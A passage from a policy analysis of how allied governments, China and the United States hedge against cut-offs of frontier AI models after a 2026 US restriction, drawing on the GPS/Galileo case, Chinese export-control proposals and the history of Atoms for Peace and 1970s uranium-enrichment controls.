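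Most of the public money predates the shutdown. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. It includes a proposed law intended to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, according to Fortune (2026). Britain's Sovereign AI Unit opened its £500 million investment phase in April. A British hardware plan published in June includes a £750 million supercomputer for 2030, and officials must have begun work on it much earlier. India added four computing programmes in the first half of the year, many of them after its February summit. The United Arab Emirates and Japan were already the largest disclosed spenders. There is no clear sign so far that the Gulf states, India or Japan started new programmes because of the shutdown, and in November Qatar agreed to a deal for up to 300,000 American chips.

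European ambitions at the frontier have, if anything, shrunk since June. Two days after the shutdown, Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that it had united European leaders in calling for their own frontier models. By mid-September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, was arguing that Europe could benefit from frontier technology without developing it. mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026) describes a new mantra in Brussels, that Europe need not own the models as long as it can run them. Mistral, the leading European developer, called this a strategic mistake because much of the value stays with whoever builds the frontier models. Mistral would gain from the opposite policy, but its point is serious.

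Evidence of actual switching is thin, and most of it concerns cloud services and security software:

- Governments have begun to award contracts on sovereignty grounds. In April the Commission awarded four cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year at most. Berro and Ersen, in *Europes cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant*, found that providers still complained in November of long migrations and few completed sales.
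- Hale (2026), in *European firms are ditching US cybersecurity firms*, reports that European security vendors' sales grew 35 per cent in two years, against 8 per cent for American vendors, which still hold 62 per cent of the market.
- Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), from the German digital industry association, found that 96 per cent of companies would prefer German AI. This is a stated preference and cost them nothing to express.
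- European Cloud (2026) summarises a survey of 5,600 German companies by the ifo Institute. It found that 88 per cent use American cloud services, software or AI, and that 42 per cent of those aware of the risk plan no counter-measures.

No published procurement or usage figures show a shift away from American frontier models that began in June. Chinese open models have gained much traffic on OpenRouter, but mostly before June. Large companies seem to be adding suppliers, and Traders Union's *European firms reduce reliance on American AI providers* names Siemens, Renault and Orange among those that use several. Five months is too short for ministries to change systems, so these figures can't rule out a slower shift. They fit the calculation above, in which a frightened partner buys a backup and keeps using the American service.

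### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is the best-known case of allies duplicating an American service. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until May 2000, so a receiver's position could be wrong by as much as 100 metres. Afterwards it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove allies and rivals to build alternatives. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

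The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, and EU ministers approved it in 2002, after the degradation had ended. Private investors were supposed to pay much of the cost, but negotiations with them collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. The EU budgeted €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013 and about €7 billion for the following seven years, which also covered a smaller companion system. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, 17 years after the proposal.

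Fear of being denied GPS was only one motive for building Galileo. The Commission also wanted aerospace jobs, a share of the growing market for receivers and services, and a system under civilian control, since the American military runs GPS. European governments had learned from the 1999 war in Kosovo how heavily their forces relied on American ones, and President Jacques Chirac of France warned in 2001 that Europe would become a vassal without such projects. An American promise not to deny access would have removed only the first motive. A similar promise about AI would still leave governments with other reasons to pursue sovereign AI, including jobs, local languages and data protection.

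Europe kept using GPS alongside its own system, Galileo. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make the two systems' civilian signals compatible, and most new phones now use both. American leverage over European navigation shrank even though hardly anyone gave up GPS, so counting the users who leave a system can miss much of the leverage its provider has lost.

Galileo could arrive late because a navigation signal stays useful for decades, but a copy of a frontier model would be obsolete if it took 17 years to build. Partners today, however, can download a free substitute while they wait, which partners in the 2000s could not do.

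### What partners can control, layer by layer

The most complete count of national programmes is CNAS's index *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026. It includes only government-backed projects with material public investment and an explicit link to national strategy. It lists 184 such projects, spread across 67 countries according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). In the table below, the shares of projects come from CNAS and the cost estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski.

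| Layer | What governments are doing | Rough cost to a state starting with little | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Buying them, with Nvidia supplying 45 per cent of infrastructure projects | Out of reach | Nearly everything |
| Data centres and inference | 59 per cent of all projects | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips, and often servers and cloud software |
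| Frontier training | No country outside the United States and China is on course for it | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Chips and much of the expertise |
| Adapted open models | Usually retraining foreign models on local data | Less than $10 million per model | The original model, which its developer cannot recall |
| Data, law and testing | 9 per cent of projects build datasets | Modest legal costs, plus tens of millions a year for testing and staff | Little |

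More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. So American companies take part in about half of the projects meant to reduce dependence. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's exposure from American clouds to American chips. This is still an improvement for the owner, because Washington can't easily switch off chips that have already been exported.

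The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April. The data stop in June, so the rise began before the shutdown could affect it. Although many countries have projects, ten governments account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes that many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

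Some governments train models from scratch, but all of these models are far behind the frontier. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for a South Korean government programme on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, that run took 3 to 7 × 10²⁴ operations, depending on how much of the work used faster 8-bit arithmetic. That is roughly 1 per cent of Epoch's compute estimate for Grok 4. Such models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and CNAS reports that the adapted version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

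Europe could go further by pooling its resources. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, and a cluster of that size could match Grok 4's training compute in about two months. In late 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimated that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe hosted 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. It warned that Europe might have to choose between deep dependence on foreign systems and relative economic and strategic decline.

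### The partners' own hedge

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without frontier developers combine several measures. Four of them bear directly on a cut-off:

- Governments negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models.
- They run inference for sensitive public services on computers they control.
- They keep the weights of an open model as a fallback and regularly practise switching to it.
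- They share the cost of larger facilities with neighbours.

They also advise using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries. That way, a ministry's work would slow but not stop if Washington cut off access.

Having a fallback is a robust strategy, in the RAND sense, for a government that buys its AI. If it is never cut off, the government has spent perhaps a few hundred million dollars and can keep confidential files on its own machines. If it is cut off, the fallback limits the loss. Trying to build a frontier model does much worse in most futures, because the money is lost if the project falls behind. Relying on one American supplier is the cheapest option while the US government stays friendly, but the worst option if it does not.

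The fallback has two weak points, hardware and the supply of new models. A government needs enough chips to run the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for Kimi K3, so 1,000 chips could run about 15 such groups, which might serve a government's sensitive work but not a whole economy. The chips would probably be American. The best open models are mostly Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. A government could keep using the copies it already had, but they would become outdated.

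Hosting an American model locally offers less protection than it appears to, because protection depends on who controls the weights and the software. After the shutdown, France's AI and Digital Council warned that a data centre on French soil doesn't necessarily protect users from an American software cut-off, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5*.

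### Is frontier training too expensive for partners to leave?

Sceptics reply that partners have no workable alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training a single frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre nearly $40 billion. The British government's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. According to a commentary in Res Publica, American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and European developers a handful.

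A partner can reduce American leverage without matching the frontier, which sceptics rightly doubt it can do. It only needs a fallback model good enough to make a cut-off bearable. Sorting security alerts, deciding which software to repair first and reviewing code often don't need the best model, and a good fallback keeps getting cheaper as training methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski don't think a fallback is enough for cyber defence, because attackers may have better models than the defenders.

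James Lewis of CEPA overstates the case when he says that disappointed customers "won't turn to Europe", which leaves China as the only alternative supplier. About three fifths of the foreign models that governments have adapted for national use are American. But five countries, including Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, now use Alibaba's Qwen, which was largely absent from such projects before 2025. American open-weight models may therefore do more to keep partners on American technology than threats to withdraw closed models.

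The speed of takeoff determines how good the fallback has to be. In a slow takeoff, an open model four months behind can do most ordinary work, and partners have years to move their systems. A cut-off in 2026 would have had its main effect by about 2030, when the new supercomputers are running and contracts come up for renewal. Partners could then leave, contrary to what sceptics expected.

In a fast takeoff, partners could use only what they already had, and even a recent open model would soon fall far behind. They would badly need access to American AI, and Washington would have more leverage than at any other time, unless it had already frightened them into preparing. Washington is therefore better off saving its leverage for a real emergency than using it in lesser disputes.

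### Access guarantees

A guarantee works by lowering the partner's estimate of p, the chance of a cut-off, or the loss it would suffer from one. Neither has to fall to zero. In the example that opened this section, a partner with no backup will continue without one as long as it puts the chance of a cut-off below 12.5 per cent.

Published criteria for restrictions lower p for anyone who does not meet them. Elly Rostoum of CEPA wants the administration to specify who decides whether a threat is serious enough, what quality of evidence they need and what process they follow. Woodward and Rogoyski would add consultation before a restriction, exemptions for allies and legal remedies, as in agreements on energy or defence supplies. They also suggest that export packages include enforceable promises of continuity. Exemptions would be the most useful of these measures for hospitals and national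 cyber agencies, because those institutions could keep using a model that officials had withdrawn from everyone else.

A notice period lowers the loss, but it has to be long. Assume the partner begins moving on the day it receives notice:

- With three months' notice, the loss falls from $3 billion to $2.4 billion without a backup, and from $600 million to $200 million with one. The backup is still worth buying once p exceeds about 14 per cent.
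- With ten months' notice, the losses are $1 billion and $200 million, and the backup is worth buying only if p exceeds 37.5 per cent.

Three months' notice would therefore barely change the partner's decision, though it would spare hospitals a sudden loss of service. Ten months' notice would change it, but no government could wait that long to withdraw a model that was helping attackers, and in a fast takeoff ten months might be longer than the whole emergency. Advance notice suits restrictions imposed for commercial or diplomatic reasons, where the delay puts nobody in danger.

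A treaty would bind the United States more firmly than a letter from a cabinet secretary, but most such agreements allow exceptions for national security, and a president can withdraw. Partners would trust a treaty more if they could penalize the United States for breaking it. Woodward and Rogoyski mention ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in chipmaking lithography, as one source of bargaining power, though Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. A promise from an AI company is even less reliable, because the company must obey its own government, as Anthropic did.

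The strongest guarantee would be to give the partner a copy of the model's weights, perhaps encrypted, with a neutral party releasing the key if the United States broke its word. The United States could then no longer withhold that model, and there would be another copy to steal, so this makes sense only for models it could tolerate losing.

GPS offers a better compromise. In 2007 the US government announced that its future GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal worldwide, though its forces could still jam the signal over a battlefield. The promise was credible because the new satellites would lack the equipment to break it. But the announcement came eight years after the European Commission proposed Galileo, too late to affect the decision to build it.

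For AI, the equivalent would be a guaranteed minimum service. The United States could promise vetted allied institutions permanent access to any model that had been in service for, say, six months, and keep the right to withhold newer ones. By then partners could often find a comparable open model, so Washington would give up little. The guarantee would need an exception for serious flaws discovered later, but the United States would then have to supply a repaired version or the previous model within days. The guarantee would help less in a fast takeoff, when a six-month-old model might be nearly useless beside the newest one, but a hospital or a power company would at least keep a working system.

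## China's strategy judged across the same scenarios

For a partner that wants a fallback from American AI, the cheapest option is usually a Chinese open model, so the partner's plans depend partly on decisions in Beijing. The American hedges also depend on those decisions, because a threat to withhold a model is weaker if China gives away a comparable one, and restricting chip sales achieves less if Huawei can supply the same buyers.

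### AI Plus, robots and chips

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the "AI Plus" initiative in a 2025 opinion on using AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport, energy and government. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, one of the initiative's targets is for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027. Rhodium calls the targets vague. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as much as a rebuilt production line, China could reach 70 per cent without becoming much more productive.

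*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a House committee, describes the rest of the policy. The latest five-year plan prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that AI controls, and a new $138 billion national venture capital fund has the same focus. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, particularly on semiconductors.

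Chinese developers make their models efficient to run, partly because they have few chips. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each token, and some store the weights at low precision to save memory. Their open models are popular abroad, though American companies with closed models earn far more from direct sales. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also expanding their cloud services in emerging markets.

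Chan cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, with Huawei supplying about half of that. Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. In 2026 Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators. But each chip is much less powerful than Nvidia's best, and the projection Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power this year. The 41 per cent share also overstates Chinese progress, because the US and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales.

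Chipmaking tools are the main bottleneck. ASML cannot sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, so Chinese factories use an older generation and expose each fine layer several times, which makes more chips fail and each one cost more. The chipmaker SMIC is testing the first of these older immersion machines to be built in China. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built an extreme ultraviolet prototype, but Chan thinks commercial use is likely years away.

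Beijing has also discouraged imports. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025) relays reports that Chinese authorities told companies in August 2025 to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips, and later barred ByteDance from using them in new data centres. Import figures exclude smuggled Nvidia chips and those that Alibaba and ByteDance have rented in South-East Asia, so they understate how much China relies on American hardware.

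### Racing, spreading or both

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across industry and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. Spending is consistent with this. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. When Chan testified in April, the four largest American cloud and platform companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each.

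The order to stop buying Nvidia chips is better evidence of when Beijing expects superintelligence than Chinese companies' spending is, because those companies are short of capital and might spend more if they could. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would want every good chip it could get. Beijing gave up some computing power to build a domestic chip industry that will take much longer to mature.

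Chinese companies sound more as if they are racing. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, told employees in July that the company was still pursuing AGI, and Rhodium finds the same ambition at DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September to develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, several times the size of most current ones. Chan himself compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project.

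Rhodium concludes that China has not abandoned the frontier race, but that a shortage of compute has pushed it towards deployment. This is the most convincing reading, because it explains both the companies' ambitions and the state's priorities. A short calculation supports it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a 25th of Epoch's figure for Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, developers with that much compute should be about three years behind:

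log₂(25) ≈ 4.6 halvings, and 4.6 × 8 months ≈ 37 months

The best Chinese open models trail the frontier by months. Distillation, better algorithms and compute that outsiders have not counted could each help explain why the gap is so small. Chan argues that distillation brings only limited gains and that Chinese laboratories have made real advances of their own. In any case, companies with so little compute would not be this close unless they were still trying to catch up.

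Nobody can tell from this what Beijing would do with plenty of compute. Once China makes its own chips in volume, where they go will be a useful sign. If most go into a few very large training clusters, the state has probably joined the race. If they go to hospitals, factories and city governments, Chan's reading will look more plausible.

### Does China have an adoption advantage?

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds it unclear whether China leads in AI adoption, as many American commentators assume, because surveys contradict each other.

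| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The three surveys covered different people and used different questions, so they may all be roughly right. SAS found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, while McKinsey found Chinese respondents more likely to use it regularly for work, by 25 per cent to 15. Microsoft found a much higher rate of use in the United States, but because China's population is larger, it has about 150 million users against 58 million Americans. The newest survey is a year old, and many people have started using AI since.

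China's lead is clearer in factories and electricity. It had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States, and it generates more than twice as much electricity. The robot count shows that Chinese manufacturers have experience automating at scale, but it is weaker evidence of AI use because many factory robots repeat programmed movements without any AI. The United States leads in cloud computing, and CSIS thinks China's low cloud adoption makes it harder to upgrade software across many companies at once.

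National adoption figures also combine the use of American and Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, so it counts as American adoption but also adds to Chinese influence, which is a success for a strategy that depends on spreading AI.

### When leads fade and when they compound

China's emphasis on adoption makes sense if a lead in frontier models does not last. Economists usually expect such leads to fade, because rivals invest and imitate, and each further improvement gets harder. Britain lost its lead in machinery, as the United States did its dominance in semiconductors. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), White House economists asked whether AI might make some countries pull away from the rest, as industrialisation once did.

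Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, works out what would have to be true for that to happen. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead keeps growing by itself, until the follower's policies can no longer restore the balance in any useful time. His model has a leader and a follower, and splits the difference in their incomes per person into three gaps:

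income gap = α × capital gap + (1 − α) × (technology gap + deployment gap)

The gaps are differences in logarithms, and α is capital's share of output. Technology means how good the AI is, and deployment means how much effective labour AI adds across the economy.

If α is one third and the leader is twice as strong on all three measures, its income per person is 2^(5/3), or about 3.2, times the follower's. If the follower copies the leader's models perfectly, the technology gap disappears, but the leader still has twice the income per person. Distillation and open weights can therefore close the gap in models but leave a large gap in income.

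The formula also explains why China's approach could work. With equal capital, a country whose AI is half as good can match the leader's income if it deploys twice as much AI. But deploying AI takes chips, so a country with too few of them cannot deploy more.

Sytsma identifies three feedback loops that could make a lead compound:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research.
- In a development flywheel, wide use produces experience that improves the models, which leads to wider use.
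- With a hardware moat, income from AI pays for more computing power, which produces more income.

He ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In his summary, between 40 and 60 per cent of them ended with the leader at least 100 times richer per person and still pulling away. About 96 per cent of those outcomes involved AI improving AI. Only 82 combinations reached that outcome without it, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, and the fastest cases took three years.

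These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of the real future. The model assumes that AI works reliably and can completely replace human labour, and it leaves out alliances and third countries. It is more useful for comparing mechanisms. In the model, a lead rarely compounded through wide use alone, so China is unlikely to dominate just by deploying more AI, and the United States should worry less about that outcome than about losing sales. Compounding through compute is more dangerous for China because compute is its weakest point.

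Sytsma also tested whether a follower could avoid the extreme outcome by slowing the leader's frontier research and restricting its ability to expand. Without an intelligence explosion, this worked in more than 90 per cent of cases, even if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer. With an intelligence explosion, it worked in only 12 per cent. Weak early action worked better than strong late action.

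China has some means of slowing the United States. Rhodium describes China's control over critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, which American manufacturers need for robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. Restricting these supplies would do more to slow the spread of American AI into the physical economy than to slow an intelligence explosion, which would happen first in data centres, where a shortage of magnets matters less.

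A large lead in technology would not automatically become a lead in power either. CNAS (2026) argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and might find some uses unworkable or too expensive. China could therefore still compete if its factories and public services absorb AI faster, although it would have little time to do so in a fast takeoff.

### Beijing's own controls on models

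Cheap open models are China's most successful AI export, and Beijing is considering how far to restrict them. By July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, open and closed, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, in Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). They would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. The bans include AI that writes and mutates malicious code. For large models, exporters would need a licence to transfer the weights, source code or training methods of any model that meets one of three tests:

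- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is estimated to have reached the first threshold, and that only four since mid-2024 have passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third test could apply to almost any popular model, because the draft does not name a ranking body and one narrow ranking might be enough.

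The proposal is much more lenient than its list suggests. The ministry told Xinhua that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for almost automatic licences, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Companies running models on their own clouds abroad could also get automatic licences. The controls would not cover customers who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model.

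On 17 November, two days after the comment period closed, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft. But exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, so the system has not stopped publication.

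Beijing would still gain the power to stop it, because officials who grant licences automatically in 2027 could refuse them in 2028. China would then have an option similar to Washington's to withhold models, though only future ones. Its thresholds would be published, whereas Anthropic had no published thresholds before the June shutdown.

Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba has already released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of new models. The proposed ban may not be the only reason, since closed models earn more money and researchers at CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

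China could also build on its existing rules for domestic services. Since 2023, providers of chatbots and similar public services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, expects officials to add tests of cyber and autonomous abilities to this system and to allow monitored remote access before downloadable weights. Open release would be the hardest decision because it has won China many foreign users but cannot be undone.

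If China moved in that direction, foreign users of Chinese models would depend on continued access as much as users of closed American models already do. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, sees uncertainty for Indian companies over future releases and commercial use. The case for keeping copies of the weights and a second supplier therefore applies to Chinese models too.

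### What China's hedge lacks

China's policy hedges against losing access to American technology. The government accepts weaker chips today so that the United States cannot stop Chinese industry later, and it spreads its effort across models, robots and manufacturing. In a slow takeoff this has little downside, because Chinese companies can keep adapting existing methods while domestic chips improve.

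In a fast takeoff, the same policy makes China's position worse. It gives up American chips in the years when they would matter most, and the domestic replacements might arrive after the leading country's advantage has started to compound. China's leaders could decide to race once they saw the evidence, but factories and chipmaking tools take years to build. The policy therefore protects China against American export controls much better than against a short timeline. A Chinese official who took that risk seriously would buy or rent every foreign chip available while building the domestic industry.

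China's subsidies and its dependence on foreign buyers also weaken its strategy. CSIS finds that subsidies, mostly from local governments, encourage so many companies to compete that profits fall. Total profits in electric vehicles dropped by a third between 2017 and 2024. About a third of industries receive support for only one year, and this unpredictability makes investors cautious. Rhodium adds that China needs foreign buyers for its connected devices and networks. If the G7 countries and their partners adopt security standards that exclude Chinese equipment, factories built for a world market would have too few customers.

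### Which American moves still work

Washington's assumptions about containing China looked weak even before this year. Rhodium Group observed in early 2025 that American policy relied on Chinese chipmakers being too busy supplying the home market to compete abroad. A chip shortage limits exports of Huawei data centres, but it does not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model and running it on American chips.

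| Possible world | How China's strategy does | American moves it weakens | American moves it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress, easy to copy (World Seven) | Very well, if foreign markets stay open | Withholding models, and threatening partners with a cut-off | Selling chips and clouds, and publishing good open models |
| Gradual progress, hard to copy (World Five) | Fairly well in manufacturing, less well in frontier services | Charging high prices for routine AI work | Selling better models abroad, and controls on chipmaking tools |
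| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Poorly if it lacks the chips to run many copies | Keeping models closed to preserve a lead | Keeping most compute at home |
| Superintelligence, hard to copy (World One) | Badly, because a compute lead can compound | Expanding robot production that needs Chinese materials | Keeping compute at home, protecting weights and withholding models |

China's strategy damages American policy most in World Seven, where threatening to cut off a partner mostly pushes that partner to use Qwen. American companies can still compete there on price and quality, and on chips that China cannot yet match.

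Even in World One, where China's strategy does worst, the United States would need secure supplies of magnets, batteries and electrical equipment, because a lead in software is less useful if the country cannot build the machines that use it. Stockpiles and allied factories take years to prepare, so Washington would have to start building them while it still appeared to be in World Seven.

Whether Beijing is racing matters less in the two gradual scenarios, because Chinese companies would sell cheap models and robots either way. It matters more if superintelligence is near, because a China still concentrating on adoption would need time to change course. Officials in Washington therefore have reason to watch how China allocates its chips, since they could otherwise mistake a large deployment programme for preparations to race.

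## What Atoms for Peace and Cold War export controls show

The United States has attached conditions to exports of strategic technology since the 1950s. It sold reactors and uranium fuel to countries it hoped would never build a bomb, and it worked with allies to keep advanced machinery from the Soviet bloc. In the 1990s it limited exports of fast computers by country and restricted exports of encryption software. None of these goods is quite like AI, but historians know how each policy turned out.

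### Atoms for Peace

By the end of 1953, Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested atomic bombs. In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower (1953) predicted that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually have the same knowledge. In today's terms, he expected catching up to be easy. If secrecy was going to fail, the United States could at least choose the terms on which it shared what it knew.

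Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would guard this "bank" of material and distribute it for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. The first contributions would be small, and the scheme could start without the worldwide inspection system that the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on.

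The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but its fuel bank never became the main channel for nuclear trade. Most American exports went through bilateral deals under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to a 1975 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Act required an "Agreement for Cooperation" with the recipient's government before the United States could supply nuclear fuel. Terms varied by country. Israel's 1955 agreement covered only research, and Iran's let it hold about 6 kilograms of American enriched uranium at a time. Partners promised peaceful use and usually accepted safeguards, under which inspectors compare the material a country has declared with what they find in its plants.

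The United States had leverage over other countries' nuclear programs because they needed enriched fuel. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors need 2 to 3 per cent and weapons need more than 90, so a country that bought an American reactor also needed someone to enrich its fuel. In early 1975 the United States was still the only country enriching uranium for others on a large scale. In a 1957 report quoted in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), the National Security Council expected American "pre-eminence" in civilian nuclear technology to make safeguards more acceptable abroad. American cloud computing providers give the United States similar leverage today.

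### India's 1974 test and the tighter rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement and that used American heavy water. India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither had obtained the right to send inspectors. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promises.

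Any uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium as it runs. One like CIRUS makes roughly 0.9 grams a day for each megawatt of heat. CIRUS produced up to 40 megawatts, so if it ran at 70 per cent of capacity, its yearly output was

40 MW × 365 days × 0.7 × 0.9 g ≈ 9.2 kg

By common estimates, the 1974 device contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the reactor could make enough for a bomb in less than a year. India also needed a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and it had built one in the 1960s.

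Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days. In 1975 the main supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common export guidelines. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by requiring customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. Miller notes that the Suppliers Group adopted the same condition only in 1992, so for 14 years customers who disliked the American terms could seek other suppliers.

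In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years. When it later required new safeguards, India refused them, and the United States stopped supplying the fuel. France took over under a 1982 agreement. India kept its weapons option and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

American pressure worked better before a sale, because a buyer that has not yet received a plant has much less to bargain with. Miller lists Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan as countries that sought enrichment or reprocessing technology from abroad in the 1970s. In each case Washington at least partly succeeded in stopping the export or strengthening its safeguards.

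### The 1974 halt to enrichment contracts

Three weeks after India's test, the United States damaged its own leverage for a reason unrelated to the test. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's three enrichment plants, was running out of capacity. It had told customers to sign contracts eight years before first delivery, with a transitional deadline of 30 June 1974 for reactors that needed fuel sooner. European utilities hesitated and then rushed to sign, partly because the oil crisis had sped up their nuclear programmes.

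GAO gives the figures in megawatts of reactor capacity. The commission had signed contracts for 273,000 and had requests for another 91,000, but its plants could serve at most about 320,000:

273,000 + 91,000 − 320,000 = 44,000 megawatts too many

On 9 June the commission stopped signing fuel contracts. It made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel. Those contracts would lapse unless each country agreed to new cooperation terms by September 1975 or a later date both sides accepted.

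Everyone else waited while officials argued over the remaining capacity. The usual first-come, first-served rule would have given western Europe one firm contract out of the 33 it wanted, and Japan 25 out of 27. Officials moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. In August they announced that 33 foreign requests and all 15 domestic ones would get firm contracts. The other 45 foreign customers got contracts that depended on American regulators allowing power companies to recycle plutonium as fuel. The commission would sign no more long-term contracts after that.

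Three days before he left office, Nixon promised to honour the 45 conditional contracts whatever the regulators decided. The contracts depended on a trade in plutonium, which India's test had just made alarming. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing.

America's European competitors existed before the halt. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had already formed Urenco, which enriches uranium in centrifuges. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the industry, France was excluded from Urenco and set up Eurodif with Spain, Italy, Belgium and Iran. Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, shows that in February the two sides were already preparing to discuss expanding Europe's capacity. The halt gave them another reason to build, just as fear of losing GPS gave supporters of Galileo another reason to build it. GAO warned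 that the United States might lose its leverage as a dominant supplier, including its influence over the spread of weapons.

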